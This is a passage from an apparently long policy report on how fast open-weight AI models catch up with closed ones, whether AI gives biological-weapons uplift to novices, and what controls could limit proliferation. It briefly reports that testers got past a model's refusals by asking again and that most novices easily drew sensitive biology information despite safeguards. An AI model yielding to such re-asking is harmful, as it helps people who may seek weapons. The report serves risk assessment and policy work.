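| October 2025 | General ability, best models from 2023 to 2025 | 3.5 months | Epoch AI |
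| April 2026 | General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | CAISI |
| May 2026 | General ability, best models since January | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | Cyber skills, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 months | AISI |
| September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| October 2026 | Cyber skills, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months | Raschka |

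Estimates of the lag vary partly because they use different rules for deciding when an open model has caught up. In its May study, Epoch AI took the best open model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and looked for the latest date when the leading closed model was not significantly better. Under this rule, an open model could count as caught up even if its score was slightly lower. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six. Dividing the average gap on the index by the frontier's yearly gain gives a similar result. Open models were eight points behind on average, and the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year according to Epoch AI, which implies a lag of about seven months.

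The lag also grows between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published it on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, because no better open model had come out. Raschka found that the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. CAISI's estimate may be longer partly because it covers one model, while Epoch's averages follow whichever open model was best at the time.

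AISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in two ways. On 70 short tasks, the model did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In longer attacks on simulated company networks, it matched a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it had fewer of these simulations. The simulations also had no human defenders, so neither test shows how the models would do against a well-protected company.

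The open models were also cheaper to use. One long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, however. Safeguards hardly slowed the testers down. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a task, but the testers got past its refusals by asking again.

A model can match the best models in one skill and be well behind them in another. Z.ai reported that its GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on a test of finding software flaws, against 83.8 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos 5. On a test of building working attacks, it scored 54.4 per cent, against 78 per cent for Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. A lag in general ability is therefore only a rough guide to when a particular dangerous capability will spread.

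### Is the lag shrinking?

In June 2026 Jamie Dborin, who founded the AI company Doubleword, extended the trend on one popular index and found that open-source models' lag behind the frontier would reach zero on 3 December. He did not take the result very seriously. When he repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag stayed flat at just under five months (Dborin, 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*). On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on a different index from the same testing firm.

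The other evidence is mixed. AISI found that the lag in cyber skills was between six and ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025 and had since narrowed. Epoch's average for general ability rose from three and a half months to four, but the 90 per cent range around the earlier figure ran from 1.1 to 5.3 months, so the increase may not be real. The lag has also varied a lot between releases. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model was level with the best closed models on Epoch's index for a few weeks in 2024.

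The danger can grow even if the lag between open and closed models stays the same. If open models stay four months behind while the frontier advances, they will reach each new dangerous capability about four months after closed models do. AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its results whether open models would repeat the sudden jump in cyber skills that two closed models had made in April.

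### Why the real lag is longer

Most published estimates of the lag depend on public benchmarks. Developers can study the questions or methods of these benchmarks and tune a model to do well on them without improving it equally at other work. Epoch AI reports that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, which developers cannot prepare for, plausibly because open-weight developers tune their models more aggressively to the public ones. A model that seems to be four months behind may therefore be further behind on unfamiliar tasks, including most real attacks.

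The measurements also start too late, because they usually count from the day a closed model went on general sale, and its developer had it before then. A developer may also never put its best model on general sale, as with Claude Mythos Preview. If a developer kept a model to itself for three months before releasing it, and an open model matched it four months after the release, the capability would have taken seven months to spread, but the published lag would be four months.

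This extra time helps defenders only if somebody uses it. Software companies and governments have the full seven months to prepare if the developer tells them what its unreleased model can do, but four months if it doesn't.

### From data centres to home computers

The best open-weight models usually run on servers, but smaller ones that run on a home computer follow soon after. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models that fit on a single top gaming graphics card, priced under $2,500, matched the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch warned that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in practical use may be somewhat longer.

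A person who runs a model at home needs no account with an AI company or cloud provider, so neither can notice what the person is doing or cut off access. But one graphics card can do only a limited amount of work. A criminal group that wanted to attack thousands of companies at once would still do better to rent servers, which would leave more traces.

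## Does AI make biological weapons accessible to people without expertise?

The best AI models now score higher than most virologists on written tests of laboratory problem-solving. But in the largest public trial in a laboratory, beginners using mid-2025 models were no more likely to finish the work than beginners with only the internet. Researchers disagree about which result better predicts what an attacker could do with a model from late 2026.

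### What AI would have to provide

AI increases the number of people who can make biological weapons only if it gives someone an ability they lack and no other obstacle stops them. It could explain what to do, help work out why an experiment failed, or design something new. A person would still have to obtain materials, do the work by hand and avoid the police.

The chance of completing the whole task is the product of the chances of completing each step:

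P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p is the chance of completing a step once the person has completed the earlier ones. If a task has five steps and a beginner has a 50 per cent chance at each, the beginner has about a 3 per cent chance of finishing. AI would double that to about 6 per cent if it made one step certain, and raise it to about 17 per cent if it increased the chance at every step to 70 per cent. Modest help with every step can therefore raise the chance of finishing more than perfect help with one. But if the person cannot do one of the steps at all, the chance of finishing is zero, however much AI helps with the others.

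### Tests of knowledge

The best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published in April 2025. Its 322 questions cover practical laboratory problems, and 57 virologists helped to develop them, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. Each question describes an experiment and lists between four and ten statements. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that an answer counts only if it selects every true statement and no false ones, so random guessing would succeed at most about once in 16 tries.

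In *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, virologists who could search the internet averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8 per cent and did better than 94 per cent of the experts. Scores have since risen. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 56 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, or 63 per cent if refusals count as correct. Anthropic reported 58 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1.

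Other tests give similar results. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) compared 27 models on eight biology tests and found that the top score on the text-only virology questions rose more than fourfold between late 2022 and April 2025. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers a newer test about human pathogens, on which a score of 31 per cent is higher than the median expert's. Every model it compares scored between 48 and 61 per cent.

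Many of the older benchmark tasks have become too easy to distinguish between models, according to Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*. They used a statistical method that estimates each task's difficulty along with each model's ability, and found that recent gains were mostly on difficult tasks they considered relevant to real risks.

High scores on these tests are good evidence that the models contain knowledge that few people have, but weaker evidence that a beginner could use it. The expert who wrote each question had already noticed the important details of the failed experiment and included them. A beginner in a laboratory may not notice those details, and so may not know what to ask.

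### Trials with and without AI

Controlled trials measure uplift more directly, by comparing people who have AI with people who have only the internet. The early trials asked participants to plan a biological attack on paper. In 2024 OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, giving GPT-4 to some people in each group. Those with GPT-4 gave more accurate answers, scoring 0.88 points out of ten higher among the biologists and 0.25 higher among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. That year, Christopher Mouton and colleagues at the research organisation RAND also found no significant difference between plans written with and without AI.

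Newer models helped beginners a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 beginners on difficult biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 were about four times as accurate as those who could not. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken. Nearly 90 per cent said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

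*Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary, points out that the fourfold gain raised accuracy only from about 5 per cent to 17 per cent, so beginners with AI still got most answers wrong. The models often did better alone than when beginners used them, which suggests that the beginners were using them badly. If so, beginners could gain a lot from learning to use the models they already have.

Few trials have taken place in a laboratory. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot with ten beginners, too few to give a significant result. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report a much larger trial by the research organisation Active Site. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone, using a harmless virus, on tasks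 that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests. All participants had four hours of training in how to use AI, but their only laboratory training was in safety. They had 39 four-hour sessions and could try each task as often as they liked.

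Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed all three core tasks. AI seemed to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.7 to 2.6. Their estimate for completing all three core tasks was about 1.3, so the small gains did not visibly multiply from one task to the next.

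Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges that so few participants finished that one or two lucky ones could change the main result. It concludes that AI probably did not have a large effect, but that a more precise estimate would need a larger sample. A trial of this size would probably have missed a doubling of the completion rate. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, the AI users came to think that AI was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

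Trained biologists seem to gain more from AI, at least in written plans. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes trials that included 33 people with doctoral-level training in biology. Those with AI scored 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, but none of their plans was fully viable.

| Trial | Participants | Models | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
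| OpenAI, planning, 2024 | 50 biologists and 50 students | GPT-4 | Small gains, not significant |
| Zhang and colleagues, computer tasks | 57 beginners | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and others | About four times as accurate |
| Hong and colleagues, laboratory | 153 beginners | Leading models of mid-2025 | No significant difference in completion |
| Anthropic, planning, 2026 | 33 trained biologists | Anthropic's models, early 2026 | 0.64, compared with 0.37 |

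### Developers' tests of their newest models

OpenAI and Anthropic both treat their best models as if they could help people without expertise make known biological weapons, though neither company has shown that the models can do this. OpenAI calls this level of capability "High". It bases its decision to treat GPT-6 Astra as High on four tests of practical laboratory knowledge, and expects the model's real ability to lie between the two scores below.

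| Test | Score | If refusals count as correct | Expert benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems | 56% | 63% | 31% |
| Errors in published methods | 41% | 45% | 54% |
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | 63% | 90% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished methods | 48% | 63% | 36% |

GPT-6 Astra passed the expert benchmark on three of the four tests, though it passed one of those three only if refusals are counted. OpenAI thinks two of the tests may now be too easy, and it describes the "High" label as a precaution that could change after further laboratory trials.

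A model reaches Anthropic's equivalent threshold if it can significantly help people with, for example, a science degree. Anthropic finds it difficult to tell whether Claude Mythos 5.1 has reached this threshold, but applies the safeguards that would be required if it had. A model would reach the company's much higher second threshold if it could replace the few world-leading specialists that a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of this because it had few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only an expert would catch.

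Those mistakes matter more to a beginner than to a specialist. In Anthropic's tests, people who knew how to challenge the model's advice usually caught its errors, while others carried them forward. Biology experts gave its help a median rating of two out of four, which meant it saved them meaningful time. One of three chemistry experts rated it zero, and the other two rated it equal to a knowledgeable specialist. Ratings from a panel this small can vary widely depending on who is on it.

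The same company also ran a defensive exercise in which five biologists, each on a separate team, worked with AI specialists to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The teams with a plant disease specialist scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. AI had largely made up for the missing speciality, though every team still had a biologist with a doctorate.

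Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, did somewhat better in similar exercises. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's finding that the work of teams using the model would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. No team's report has scored more than three out of ten for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model has not reached the second threshold, but complains that the company has not made clear what score would have changed its mind.

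The version of this model on general sale, Claude Fable 5.2, has strong biology safeguards. Biomedical organisations must apply for the less restricted version, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Such controls do not apply to open-weight models. If open models are about as far behind closed ones in biology as in general ability, then since early 2026 anyone has been able to download models equivalent to those in Active Site's trial.

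### Why beginners gained so little in the laboratory

Sceptics see the laboratory result as support for the argument from tacit knowledge, and conclude that written tests overstate real uplift.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) suggests that more participants in Active Site's trial failed because they chose the wrong materials or method, and fewer because of poor practical skills, than the original analysis implied. The paper uses the trial's transcripts and notebooks to examine a task that began with a choice of materials and a method, which participants could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis suggested that 56 people in the AI group had chosen correctly, of whom 12 (21 per cent) completed the task. But many of the 56 had asked for several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right materials and a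 suitable method, which raises the success rate among those who chose correctly to 41 per cent.

Many failures therefore began with a bad plan, and the models had often given bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the models of 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. This is good evidence that a new trial would find more uplift, but it doesn't show how much. The 29 people who planned correctly may have been the most able, so better advice might not bring the others up to 41 per cent.

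Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that “tacit knowledge” covers both basic techniques, which people can learn in weeks, and the judgement to diagnose an unfamiliar failure, which takes years. They think the simplest routes to misuse require only the basic techniques. The trial partly supports them, because most participants learned to grow cells within eight weeks without a teacher. But about 94 per cent did not complete the three core tasks, so learning each technique separately is much easier than completing the whole sequence.

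The trial's results also allow a rough estimate of how much AI could increase the number of capable people. Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, estimated that 250,000 science and engineering graduates are capable without AI. A 1.3-fold gain would raise that number to about 330,000, and the top of the trial's range would raise it to nearly 600,000. But the top of Righetti's range for the share who could succeed without AI was forty times the bottom, so uncertainty about how many people were already capable is much larger than any effect of AI measured in a laboratory.

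Repeating the trial with models from late 2026 and giving participants longer training in how to use them would do much to settle the dispute. Each group would need roughly 300 people to detect a doubling of the completion rate reliably. If the models gave correct advice and still only about 6 per cent of people finished, lack of practical skill would be the main obstacle. If several times as many people finished with AI as without it, the sceptics would be wrong about beginners. The trial should also include biology graduates, who have fewer obstacles to overcome, since nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of AI with trained people.

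Such trials are slow. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, says the Active Site trial took a team of four more than a year, which it attributes to a shortage of people who can run such studies rather than of money. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last session, when the models they had tested were no longer the best available. A permanent laboratory that repeated the same tasks with each generation of models would show whether uplift is growing, which a single trial cannot.

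### Biological design tools

AlphaFold and similar tools are trained on biological data rather than ordinary text, and some can propose new proteins. These proposals are most useful to people who can make and test the proteins, so the tools probably expand experts' abilities more than they increase the number of people who can do something dangerous.

General models are making biological AI tools easier to use. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes an OpenAI model from June 2026 that could reproduce published biological AI tools and do protein-design work. OpenAI's specialised biology model, GPT-Rosalind, can use more than 50 scientific tools and data sources, according to heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind*. Biologists who needed a programmer to run such software may now be able to run it themselves.

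General models can also do some of the design. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 models could design new proteins using reasoning and code, with specialised models helping to supply sequences and choose candidates. Laboratory tests showed evidence of binding to all five target molecules, and about 11 per cent of the designs worked. If each design had an independent 11 per cent chance of working, a laboratory that tested 20 would find at least one that worked about 90 per cent of the time, but a person without a laboratory would not know which ones worked. Designing a protein that binds to a chosen target is useful for making medicines, but it is much less than designing a weapon.

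OpenAI's own tests of more dangerous design skills gave lower results. GPT-6 Astra did not reach the company's warning level on any of the four current tests, but it scored 0.53 against a level of 0.60 on one that involved predicting how well variants of a harmless virus would assemble. OpenAI set these levels with advice from outside experts and describes them as preliminary.

The few known cases of worrying use also involve trained people. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases, which Anthropic made public in September 2026, in which scientists had used Claude for research that the company considered a possible weapons risk. Anthropic blocked them. Scientists have more legitimate reasons than other people to ask questions that look dangerous, so the company may flag them more often even if they are no more likely to want a weapon.

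## What could keep dangerous AI capability in a few hands?

Anthropic could block those five scientists because they were using a model on its own computers, but it could not have stopped them from using one they had downloaded. Rising costs and a limited supply of chips favour an arrangement in which a few companies run the strongest models on their own computers and decide who may use them. Governments are also considering controls that would strengthen this arrangement.

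### A lead and a monopoly

A developer has a lead if its model is better than anyone else's. It has a monopoly on a capability, such as guiding a science graduate through making a virus, if nobody else's model can do it. A developer can keep its lead for years but lose the monopoly within months. Similarly, the United States and Russia own most of the world's nuclear warheads, but seven other states also have enough to cause a catastrophe.

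A lead in AI capability protects against some threats better than others. Pilz and colleagues note that in zero-sum contests, such as financial trading or a lawsuit, a slightly better model can bring a disproportionate reward, because all the value comes from beating an opponent. Parts of computer security are similar, since defenders with the better model may find a flaw before attackers do. But an attacker who wants help with a biological virus only needs a model that is good enough for the task, even if defenders have a better one.

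### The cost of staying at the frontier

Anthropic's application to list its shares shows how much a leading developer expects to spend. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that the company had committed to about $895.4 billion of spending, most of it on compute and infrastructure. A revised filing eight days later put the figure at $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half of that falls before the end of 2030. Some of the spending may never happen, because $213.8 billion of the earlier total is conditional or can be cancelled, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026).

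Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months from October 2026, slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. It can pay, because it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, but very few organisations could take on such a bill. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and close to $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. That spending has quadrupled each year, while OpenAI's has tripled.

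However, catching up costs much less than leading. Leading developers spend part of their money on running models for customers and much of the rest on experiments. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, of which only about a tenth went on the final training runs of the models it released. A competitor that found out which experiments had worked could copy the result for a fraction of the original cost. It would still need skilled people, since staff made up 29 to 49 per cent of development costs in an earlier Epoch AI study.

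The cost of the largest training runs has also grown more slowly than total budgets. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch AI's data to show that this cost has risen about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, roughly doubling each year. The most expensive run still costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so most organisations can't afford to compete for the best model, but the cost of matching an older one is still falling.

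### Who has the computing power

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China.

Some leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, rent most of the computers they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each developer was using in December 2025, measured as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply it.

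| Developer | H100 equivalents (median estimate) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI's total computing power had grown about 17-fold in two years. Epoch AI's other estimates imply that all of China had about two million H100 equivalents, only slightly more than OpenAI.

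Organisations outside the five largest owners of AI computing power can have more of it every year even as their share of the total shrinks. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's total grew at the same rate, it rose about fivefold between early 2024 and the end of 2025. The other organisations' share fell from 37 to 29 per cent over that period, but their computing power would still have roughly quadrupled.

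Much of this computing capacity is for rent. According to Epoch AI, the leading AI developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power in May 2026, though it expects their share to grow. Epoch AI also counts dozens of smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI. Projects backed by governments outside the United States made up around 15 per cent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025.

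A shortage of chips limits how many attacks each group can carry out more than it limits how many groups can attack. Large fleets of chips matter most for work that needs many copies of a model at once. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips shipped through 2027 could have enough memory to run between 33 million and 171 million agents based on frontier models. A company with 1 per cent of that memory could run at least 330,000 agents, enough to search a great deal of software for flaws, which a criminal with one rented server could not do. But the working attacks on Firefox cost only about $1,000 each in computing, and a person asking for advice about a virus needs just one copy of the model.

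### AI that speeds up AI research

Leading developers could pull further ahead if AI does much of the work of improving AI. Pilz and colleagues suggest that a company with the best models could use them as automated researchers, whose discoveries would make the next models even better. The company would also have more chips than its competitors to run these automated researchers on.

Open-weight models were recently about eight points behind closed ones on Epoch AI's index, and the frontier was rising by 14 points a year. If automated research doubled the leaders' pace to 28 points a year while open models kept rising by 14, the gap would grow to 36 points after two years. But open models would still match today's frontier in about seven months, the same as if the leaders had not sped up.

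The leaders would have a longer monopoly on capabilities that nobody has yet. They would reach a level 28 points above today's frontier in one year instead of two, while open models would take about two years and seven months in either case. The monopoly would therefore last about 19 months instead of seven. Defenders would gain a year if the leaders gave them access.

The assumption that followers don't speed up is doubtful. They could use downloaded models for their own research, imitate the leaders' newest models, and hire the leaders' staff. Pilz and colleagues consider such hiring one of the main ways unpublished methods now spread.

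### Restricted access and screening

The simplest control is for a developer to keep a dangerous model on its own computers and choose who may use it, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The developer screens applicants by confirming who they are and why they need the model, but criminals can avoid this check by buying access through somebody else's account.

Cloud companies could also screen the people who rent chips to run open-weight models. If the five largest chip owners took part, screening would cover most of the world's computing capacity. An attacker could still go to a smaller provider or use a home computer.

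A company can restrict only its own model. *Beyond the binary*, a 2025 report from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, gives an example. Anthropic warned in 2025 that its Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. By July, DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model that anyone could download, was scoring higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure how much a model helps with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but DeepSeek had no obligation to check before releasing it.

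Voluntary restraint also becomes less reliable as more developers reach the same level, because one release is enough to give everyone a dangerous capability. Suppose seven developers each have a model with such a capability, and each has a 90 per cent chance of keeping it closed for a year. If they decide independently, the chance that all seven do so is only 48 per cent.

### Staged and licensed release

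CFG proposes a middle way between open and closed models, in which developers release a model's weights only after showing that the risks are manageable. Government institutes would set the danger thresholds and publish the tests. Models below the thresholds could be open to everyone, while access to more dangerous ones would be restricted. The tests would have to account for changes users might make to a model later. CFG cites research in which even well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards by training it further.

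A licensing law would make such a test compulsory. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals before the US Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee tests of advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Main feature | Status, 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Introduced in the Senate |
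| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators work inside AI companies | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards | Revised House bill |

Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect put the Trump administration's current approach into law. The White House has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

The FRONTIER Act has been before the House since July. The original version would require audits and incident reports and place heavier duties on larger developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Congress has been slow to act on AI. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), none of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September.

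The industry also disagrees about how strong the law should be. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today.

An American licence would cover the companies most likely to reach a dangerous capability first. It would not stop a developer in another country from publishing a similar model a few months later, which Americans could then download. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, more than twice as long as open-weight models have recently taken to catch up.

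### Export controls

Governments have tried limits on chip exports more seriously than any other control. The United States requires licences to sell many of the best AI chips to China, and restricts sales of the equipment and memory China would need to make its own. With fewer chips, Chinese developers can train fewer large models and run fewer copies of them.

The controls have probably helped keep China short of computing power. Epoch AI expects the Chinese company Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, the figure could be around 1 per cent by 2028. Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

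Smugglers have weakened the controls without defeating them. Epoch AI estimates that they brought chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total. Trade records suggest that some came through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, which American rules generally allowed in April 2026, according to Epoch AI.

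The gap in computing power has not produced an equally large gap in capability. China has about a seventh as much AI computing power as the United States, yet its developers publish many of the best open-weight models. Export controls may have weakened or delayed these models, but the models have still spread American levels of capability to everyone else within months.

Chips are also much harder to guard than bomb material. Inspectors account for plutonium in kilograms at a limited number of sites, whereas companies sell AI chips by the million for ordinary business. Bomb makers need new material for every weapon, but other people can copy a trained model without using the chips that trained it.

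The Chinese government could do more than the US government to limit the spread of Chinese models. In 2025 CFG said China's government might restrict open releases to protect its strategic interests, although Chinese developers were then planning to publish more capable models.

### Security for model weights

Restricting access to a model works only if nobody steals it. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights and set out five levels of protection. The lowest level would stop amateurs, while the highest, which would probably take years to reach, would resist the most capable states.

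Developers can make a model's weights harder to steal by keeping fewer copies, giving fewer employees access and encrypting the weights even while the model is running. They can also limit how quickly data leaves their computers. Moonshot's Kimi K2 takes up about a terabyte. A thief limited to one megabyte a second would need nearly 12 days to copy a model of that size, which would give the security team time to notice.

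Good security prevents theft from suddenly increasing the number of actors with a capability, but it cannot stop competitors from training a similar model themselves. It therefore protects a monopoly only until someone else matches the model. It is most valuable for the models furthest ahead, which are also the ones thieves most want.

### An agreement among great powers

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang combined several of these controls in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They want governments to treat AI chips somewhat like enriched uranium, recording where the chips are and who has them. They would also protect the weights of dangerous models and require technical safeguards against misuse. They argue that the United States and China should cooperate despite their rivalry, because both would suffer if terrorists obtained such models.

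"Superintelligence Strategy" also proposes a form of deterrence called "mutual assured AI malfunction". If one state seemed close to building AI powerful enough to dominate the others, its rivals could sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, by attacking data centres. Each state would hold back because it expected sabotage from its rivals.

The threat of sabotage is better suited to deterring a race for dominance than to stopping the spread of older capabilities. A rival can see a huge data centre being built, but may not notice a discovery that makes a smaller one sufficient. Even a threat that stopped the next frontier model would not affect models people have already downloaded.

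An agreement to limit dangerous releases would address that problem more directly. Chinese and American developers make most of the leading open-weight models, but the agreement would also need support from other countries because, as with nuclear exports, one supplier outside it can undo much of the others' restraint. CFG notes that Mistral, the leading French developer, treats open models as part of France's effort to become less dependent on foreign AI.

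The superpowers cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons even while they were rivals, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after the first bomb. If open-weight models stay only months behind the leading models, negotiators would have to agree much faster, probably before anyone had seen a catastrophe caused by AI.

### The value of a delay

Defenders of these controls can accept that most will eventually fail. Pilz and colleagues argue that how much society can do to prepare depends on how long other actors take to obtain a dangerous capability after a leading developer discovers it. They want developers to report such discoveries to governments, and governments to use the time to build defences.

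A delay can reduce risk even if nobody uses it to prepare. If the number of actors able to train a dangerous model triples each year, as in the earlier cost example, a one-year delay leaves a third as many at any later date as there would otherwise have been. If a capability, once it had spread, carried the 0.5 to 3 per cent annual chance of catastrophe that Esvelt estimates for a pandemic virus, keeping it closed for two years would avoid a 1 to 6 per cent chance of catastrophe in that time.

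Recent delays have been much shorter. The open release of GLM-5.3 came only four months after the restricted release of Mythos Preview. Four months is long enough for a company like Mozilla to fix many browser flaws, but probably not for a hospital to replace its old computers. The delay also does little to protect organisations that don't install the fixes.

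## Is the world safer when few actors hold catastrophic capability?

Delaying the spread of a dangerous capability is worthwhile only if the world is safer with fewer holders. Fewer holders should mean less risk, since each additional holder might cause a catastrophe. But some holders are far more dangerous than others, and a very small group could use the capability to dominate everyone else.

### The arithmetic of more actors

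Suppose that N actors each have the same independent chance, p, of causing a catastrophe in a given period. Each has a chance of 1 − p of not causing one, so the chance that none of them does is 1 − p multiplied by itself N times. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

| Chance per actor | 9 actors | 500 actors | 30,000 actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 99% | Almost 100% |
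| 1 in 10,000 | 0.09% | 5% | 95% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0009% | 0.05% | 3% |

Nine states have nuclear weapons, while Esvelt estimates that 30,000 people could make a known virus. Even a small annual risk becomes large over a long period. An actor with a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year has a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one over a century.

*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) applies this formula to biotechnology. If 180,000 people with advanced genetic skills each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a civilisation-ending plague, the median lifespan of civilisation would be 3.8 years. If the work cost $1 billion, only 2,755 people and families could pay for it, and the median would rise to 251 years. At $10 billion, 228 could pay, and the same formula gives about 3,000 years. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*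 (Sotos, 2017) had earlier estimated a median of decades to centuries, even with optimistic assumptions about human psychology.

These results depend on p, which nobody has measured. As a rough check, Esvelt's 0.5 to 3 per cent annual chance of a pandemic release among 30,000 people works out at between one in six million and one in a million per person. The top of that range matches the assumption about the 180,000, but Esvelt was describing a pandemic, which would very probably not end civilisation.

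### Unequal and connected risks

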